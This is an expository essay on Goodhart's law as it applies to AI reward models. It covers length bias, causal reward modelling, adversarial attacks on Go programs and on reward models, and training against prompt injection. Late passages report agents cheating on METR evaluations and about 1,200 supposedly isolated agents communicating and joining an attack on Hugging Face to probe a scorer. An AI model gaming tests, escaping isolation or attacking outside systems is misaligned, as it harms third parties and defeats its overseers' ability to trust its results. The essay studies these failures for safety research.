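Several papers from 2024 had reported that learned rewards rise with length and that models trained on them become wordier. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether length changes the score when correctness stays the same. It used a set of school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

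All five reward models tested failed. An older one based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the concise answers but usually preferred the wordy correct answer to the incorrect one. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. M − L/2 would make the same kind of error. However, making an answer wordier can also change its style, so the test may not completely isolate the effect of length.

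Fein and colleagues then compared a reward model's internal activations on wordy and concise correct answers, and removed the direction that best separated the two. In a best-of-64 test on mathematics problems, the average within-prompt correlation between score and length shrank in magnitude from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, which isn't surprising because the system can't learn to pad its answers during best-of-n selection.

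A correction can also look successful only because its effect is measured across different prompts together. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested an earlier method in *Reward Bias Substitution* that fits a curve to the relation between length and reward and subtracts it from the reward. On open-ended prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

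### Causal reward models

More recent methods try to teach reward models which features matter. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides them into those that weaken the influence of spurious features and those that strengthen the influence of real ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does both by adding artificial training examples. Some examples change an attribute that affects quality, so that the reward model learns to respond to it, and others change only irrelevant attributes, so that the model learns to ignore them. In the length example, adding filler at random while I stays fixed would show that length has no effect.

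The method outperformed strong baselines on a standard reward-model benchmark and on one designed to expose spurious correlations. It also improved best-of-n results, but those results are weak evidence of how it would perform against a system that learns to exploit whatever the augmentations missed.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also used reinforcement learning in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their reward model splits its internal representation into causal and non-causal factors and calculates the score only from the causal ones. During training, a second model learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal factors, and the training process changes those factors to make its predictions fail. Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, better performance from the systems trained with them, and less sensitivity to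 length and sycophancy, in both mathematics and dialogue.

These results are encouraging, but the method doesn't establish which features are causal. Length predicts preferences in natural data, so training could move it from the non-causal factors into the part that determines the score. Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data alone can't fully identify the division between causal and non-causal factors. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, concludes that learning from data without accounting for its causal structure leads to misalignment between proxy and goal. It distinguishes three causal structures, including the familiar hidden shared cause. On this account, a causal reward model needs some information beyond the correlations in natural data.

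### When one route closes

Blocking one way of raising the proxy without advancing the goal may shift optimisation to the next easiest way. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter language model against a learned reward model, with and without a length penalty. They used four random seeds for each of three penalty strengths.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
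|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

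Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation moved from length to confidence. This is plausible because hedging makes answers longer and reward models tend to penalise it. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. But Lamparth and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that greater confidence made the answers less accurate, since shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning.

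The same pressure could also have made the model more sycophantic. In a separate study of eight models, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing a user who had behaved badly were about 125 characters shorter than other answers, after controlling for model and prompt. In the training runs, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly. A correlation between two features therefore shows only that optimising for one might change the other.

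Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the developers know V for every test answer. They construct four base models with the same reward model, correction and test results. Optimisation improves V with two of the base models, though with one of these it also shifts another bias. With the other two, it lowers V. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the measurements needed to tell these cases apart.

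### How exact the causal model must be

A proxy can be quite wrong about the size of each effect and still raise V if it identifies which features affect V and in which direction. Suppose several features raise V, and the effort needed to raise each one grows as it did for informativeness. If the proxy gives every feature between half and twice its true weight, V rises at least 80 per cent as much as it would with perfect weights, however much effort goes into optimisation.

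A small weight on a feature that doesn't affect V is tolerable for a while. In the effort example, reducing the weight on filler from 1 to 0.1 means padding becomes worthwhile when informativeness reaches 20 instead of 2. Reaching 20 takes 200 units of effort instead of 2, so the proxy survives a hundred times as much optimisation. Effort still shifts to padding eventually unless the weight is zero or the supply of filler runs out.

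Garrabrant suggests using statistical methods to check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* objects that inferring causal structure is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in general. It adds that even randomised trials are inadequate unless they test every combination of factors. Twenty features that can each be present or absent have over a million combinations.

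The objection seems too strong for this purpose, because developers need to know only whether the changes a system can make would improve V, not the whole causal structure. They could add five units of filler to randomly chosen answers and ask people to judge both versions. If each unit of filler lowers V by 0.1 and each judgement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 85 pairs would usually be enough to detect the loss. If the developers collected only judgements of natural answers, they would learn only that longer ones are better, no matter how many judgements they collected.

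Such a trial covers only the changes that developers think to test. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend optimising at least two different base models against a corrected reward model, then checking the answers for changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. These checks may still miss a shift in optimisation to a feature that nobody measured.

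## Adversarial error: when something searches for the proxy's mistakes

An unmeasured feature does more damage when someone is looking for it. In adversarial error, a second party has its own goal, W, and gains when the proxy U errs in favour of W. This party can be a person, a company or the AI system that U is supposed to train.

### Who the adversary is

Outsiders often game a metric they know about. The social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it monitors. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, an agent knows that another party will select on U = V + X, and selects on W × X first.

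Suppose an employer hires by test score from candidates sent by a recruitment agency. A candidate's skill (V), the test's error (X) and the agency's commission (W) are each independently 1 above or 1 below average, which gives eight equally common types. The agency forwards only the four types for whom W × X is 1, which are overrated candidates with a high commission and underrated ones with a low commission. The average commission among these four types is still zero, but the employer then hires someone with the highest possible score, V + X = 2. That person must have a skill of 1 and an error of 1, and therefore a high commission.

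The employer's own selection has achieved the agency's goal. In the model, W and W × X are uncorrelated across all states but become correlated among the states that the first party selects. (The first part requires X to average zero, which Manheim and Garrabrant don't state.)

So far the employer has lost nothing, because the new employee has a skill of 1 either way. The employer loses when the two goals compete, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* assumes. Suppose each unit of commission reduces the value to the employer by two units, so that V is now skill minus 2W, and the test doesn't measure this reduction. Hiring the top scorer from all eight types gives an average V of 1. Hiring the top scorer from the agency's four types gives −1, which is worse than hiring at random. The correlation between U and V is 0.32 across the eight types and −0.32 across the four, even though the test measures skill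 equally well in both groups.

In a cobra effect, the first party creates the problem by paying for U, which adds U to the agent's goal. The agent then looks for a cause of U that the first party overlooked or expected to stay constant, such as the number of cobras people breed. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as metric manipulation, like padding an answer, except that the agent has a reason to look for the opportunity. They also describe a version in which the agent only selects. For example, a school paid for its average exam result might enter only its strongest pupils, which raises the average without improving anyone's learning.

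The trained system can be an adversary too. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of a "treacherous turn", where an AI behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. The true goal V is for the AI to do what people want for ever, the proxy U is doing what people want in training while it is too weak to take over, and the AI's own goal W is whatever it wants to do with the universe. Such an AI gets the same training score as a trustworthy one, so measuring its training behaviour more accurately wouldn't distinguish them.

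### Why accuracy stops helping

Suppose a judge is wrong about one input in a million, or 1,000 out of a billion possible inputs. Someone who tries inputs at random needs about a million attempts to find an error. A directed search can find one in about 20 if the errors lie close together and each attempt reveals which half of the remaining inputs contains them, because halving a billion 20 times leaves about 1,000.

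| Judge's error rate | Errors among a billion inputs | Random attempts needed | Attempts if each halves the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 million | 20 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 1 billion | 30 |

If the judge becomes a thousand times more accurate, the random search takes a thousand times as long, but the directed search needs only ten more attempts. Real searches seldom get such clear feedback, so most fall between the last two columns.

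Against a directed search, the important quantity is therefore the worst error the adversary can reach. This depends on what the adversary knows about the proxy, how long it can search and which outcomes it can bring about. The adversary needs to control only a few outcomes. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that an adversary can more easily manipulate the few worlds where U is extreme than all the worlds where U is ordinary, and doing so hardly changes the overall correlation between U and V.

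The damage also depends on how hard the designers optimise. Suppose they choose the highest-scoring entry in a design contest. V is normally distributed among honest entries, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy scores these entries perfectly. But one entry in 100 comes from an adversary who has found an error in the proxy. The adversarial entries outscore every honest one, and their V is −3.

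| Entries compared (n) | Chance that an adversary's entry wins | Average V of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | −3.00 |

Choosing among ten entries works well, but choosing among 100 is worse than picking one at random, even though the proxy is exactly right about 99 per cent of entries. A random fault with the same frequency would do the same harm, but it would stay equally rare, while an adversary who sees that the trick works can send more entries. If one entry in ten came from the adversary, the average V at n = 10 would fall from 1.10 to −1.42.

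### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is convenient for measuring this kind of error because programs play it far better than people and anyone can check who won. KataGo, a leading open-source program, estimates its chance of winning from each position and searches for moves that lead to high estimates. The estimate is a proxy, U, for winning, V. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect its weights.

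The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo misjudges. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive capture.

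Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier adversary needed only 0.13 per cent to win 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues added a fixed rule to KataGo that completely blocked the earlier adversary's trick, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the corrected program and got the stronger adversary, which used a different trick.

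When KataGo searched more positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 82 per cent at a million positions and 72 per cent at ten million, in 50 games at each setting. Optimising U harder helped here, probably because looking further ahead lets the program replace some bad estimates with better ones from later in the game. But KataGo still lost most games at ten million positions, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

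The adversary's success also depended on which program it had trained against. It had trained only against KataGo, and it won just 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But a Go expert on the research team learned the strategy by studying its games, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. An attack seems to transfer much better once someone understands why it works.

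KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of training games from positions like those the adversary exploits. The original adversary then lost all 50 of its games against one of the new networks. After more training against the improved program, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. Against a later KataGo network with more of the same defensive training, a retrained adversary won 92 per cent of games and used 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence had. They then trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the final adversary won up to 90 per cent of games against it. For the third defence, they replaced the type of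 neural network usual in Go programs, in case it was causing the weakness. The new program lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary trained against it.

The nine rounds of training did help the defender. One new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the final defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. The final adversary's win rate also fell to 42 per cent when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Wang and colleagues had already suggested that much more training of this kind might raise the computing power needed to exploit KataGo beyond what is practical.

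Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the networks didn't, which suggests that the networks had learned to recognise particular examples rather than the general concept. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, but that an attacker who can adapt has the advantage. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so they hope that more efficient ways to generate varied attacks would allow a fuller defence.

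A program's strength in ordinary play is a poor predictor of this weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for a digital card game were closely matched when they played each other, but were 28 points apart against an opponent that learned to exploit them. That comparison used only one run per defence, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### Whether larger models are harder to exploit

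In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked text classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if it made the classifier change a correct answer. On film reviews, the success rate for one family of models fell from nearly 100 per cent for the smallest model to under 20 per cent for the largest. On spam emails, one model was easier to fool than another less than one-fiftieth its size. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

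Training on examples of successful attacks helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. This protection also worked against a weaker attack that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. The larger models kept most of their protection when Howe and colleagues moved the attack to a slightly different place in the text, but no model was reliably protected when they moved it to the beginning.

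Attackers benefit from more computing power too. At every model size in the study, when the defender doubled the computing power it used, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep the same success rate. If, for example, the attacker needed only five times as much for every tenfold increase in defence, it would need 125 times as much for a thousandfold increase. An attacker that also increased its computing power a thousandfold would then have eight times what it needed. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it might eventually pass to defenders if the trend continues.

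The evidence on reward models is also mixed. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit a likely weakness. The models preferred the good response in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs on average, but each handled at least one type of alteration poorly. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good response only 21 per cent of the time when the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of alteration.

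*HARVE* compared models from different families, so differences in training might have hidden a benefit of size. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) provides some evidence for such a benefit in models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. A directed search raised the score given by a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.24 to 0.95, but raised the score given by a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family only from 0.29 to 0.35. With another 7-billion-parameter model, the search lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44. Leaving the solution unchanged would have scored higher, which suggests that the search failed. This result therefore doesn't show that the model has no large errors.

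Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) warn in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that weak attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. Their searches examined up to about 131,000 candidates for each response. They used prompts on which every reward model in the study scored the good answer above the three bad ones, then edited each bad answer until it outscored the good one or the search ran out of steps. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained on several kinds of attack.

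| Measure | Ordinary reward model | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Success of a search using the model's internals | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Success of natural-looking word changes | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks | 63.3% | 62.9% |

The two models have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so a developer who checked only that would miss the difference in robustness. Even the more robust model failed most of the time under attack. The defence did slow attacks down. Simple edits took an average of 276 steps instead of 98, counting each failed search as the full 512.

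Ordinary training is a weaker adversary than these searches, and the same defence helped against it. Tamber and colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning against both kinds of reward model. When another AI model compared their answers directly, the language model trained against the more robust reward model won about 46 per cent of the time and lost 39 to 43 per cent. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found that policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps when the reward model had trained on adversarial examples. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the defence mainly delayed the decline.

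*GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The defender's resistance to prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions, rose fairly steadily on tests kept out of training. This is encouraging, but those tests were still a fixed set of attacks. The Go defenders also did well against fixed attacks, but failed against new adversaries trained to beat them.

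### Stumbling on an error and modelling the scorer

A training algorithm can exploit an error in the proxy even if nothing in the system represents it as an error. The algorithm varies the system's behaviour and reinforces whatever scores well, so if padding scores well, the system pads more. This process finds errors that the system's ordinary behaviour already triggers, or that it can reach through a series of small changes that each raise the score.

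A more capable system may instead work out how the scorer operates and plan around it, reaching errors that random variation would almost never produce. Chance would complete the six-step plan described earlier once in a trillion attempts, but a system that reasons its way to the plan will take all six steps together. If it forms such plans in one run out of 100 before any optimisation, a limit that allows behaviour to become 100 times as likely offers no protection.

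Recent systems do exploit their tests, sometimes in ways that suggest such planning. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges instances of the model cheating on tasks in its documentation.

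METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
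| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If the true goal V is completing tasks within the rules, the last row is close to the raw proxy and the first corrects for the errors METR found. The corrected figure of 11.3 hours could be too high if some cheating went undetected, or too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

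An incident in July gives clearer evidence of systems modelling a scorer. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

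Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct final answer to any task. But they had read a published description of the evaluation and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they spent days looking for ways around this check. METR believes that OpenAI had never implemented it, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

The mistake shows that the agents were acting on a partly wrong theory about the scorer. Evading a check that doesn't exist can't raise a score, so the evaluation itself couldn't have taught them to do it. Earlier training may still have encouraged similar behaviour, because agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title.

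Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, also reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident looks more like a cobra effect than a treacherous turn, because the agents were pursuing a passing score rather than a hidden long-term aim. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis and describe them as often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than the overall pattern.

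### Whether exact definitions are necessary

Adversarial error is the best case for Wentworth's view that strong optimisation needs exact definitions. In his radio example, zero mutual information defeats an eavesdropper whatever calculation they try. But Go shows that an exact definition can be insufficient. The rules define exactly who has won a finished game, but no program can calculate the winner from every earlier position. KataGo therefore relies on a learned estimate, which the adversary exploited. An exact definition of V protects a system only where the system can apply it directly to the outcomes it is choosing between.

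Keeping the proxy's error uniformly small would prevent large mistakes in choosing, because the 2ε bound holds for any search, but this is hard to achieve. Tamber and colleagues found no training method that protected perfectly against any of their attacks, and the Go defences left very large errors that a modest search could find. The bound also compares the result only with the best option still available, so if a recruitment agency forwards only bad candidates, even a perfect test can't find a good one.

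Developers might instead keep the proxy secret. Garrabrant suggests in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that this may work against adversaries that aren't superintelligent, as when a company doesn't tell its employees which metrics it uses to evaluate them. He thinks it is unlikely to work against a superintelligent one. One reason for doubt is that feedback reveals secrets quickly. If the hidden part of a proxy is one of a million possibilities, 20 well-chosen attempts with yes-or-no answers can identify it. A system in training receives far more feedback than that, so secrecy is more likely to work for a final test than for the training reward. The July incident suggests that uncertainty about the scorer can also give a system a reason to break in and find out.

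Changing the proxy regularly could stop an adversary's learned attacks from working. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on an early version of KataGo often failed against later versions, and Tseng and colleagues propose defences that keep updating while the adversary is learning. This works only if the new proxy has different errors and the next change comes before the adversary finds them. In Go, the same basic weakness survived both retraining and a new type of network. The program with the new network lost 2.5 per cent of its games against the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

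Restricting the options reduces the number of errors within reach. If people draw up a list of 1,000 plans and the judge is wrong about one plan in a million, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it rates the whole list correctly. In that case, no search through the list can find an error. This protection disappears if the adversary helps to write the list. It also weakens when the system makes a series of choices. A Go player has at most a few hundred moves per turn, but these lead to about 10^172 possible positions, and the adversary only needed to find one type of position that KataGo misjudged.

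Garrabrant also suggests, while stressing that it isn't a good plan, that developers could choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. Suppose the aim is to reach Mars. A complicated search for a good plan might accept a proposal to build a superintelligence that gets people there and then kills them. If the only criterion is speed, a plan with that addition might lose to a faster one without it. But the fastest plan would probably involve acceleration that no human body can withstand, which would replace adversarial error with extremal error.

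The remaining possibility is a system with no motive to look for the proxy's errors, such as Turner's agent that cares about the goal itself. A much less exact proxy could then be good enough. The trained system would no longer be an adversary, but outsiders might still game the same metric.

Such a motive is hard to rule out, because training on an imperfect score rewards successful cheating as well as honest work. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But it warns that much less visible misbehaviour in a later model could be a bad sign if the model had learned to avoid detection. Suppose developers think training is equally likely to have removed a model's tendency to cheat or to have taught the model to hide it, and suppose their tests would expose hidden cheating one time in five.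 If the tests find nothing, the probability that the tendency is gone rises only from 50 to 56 per cent.
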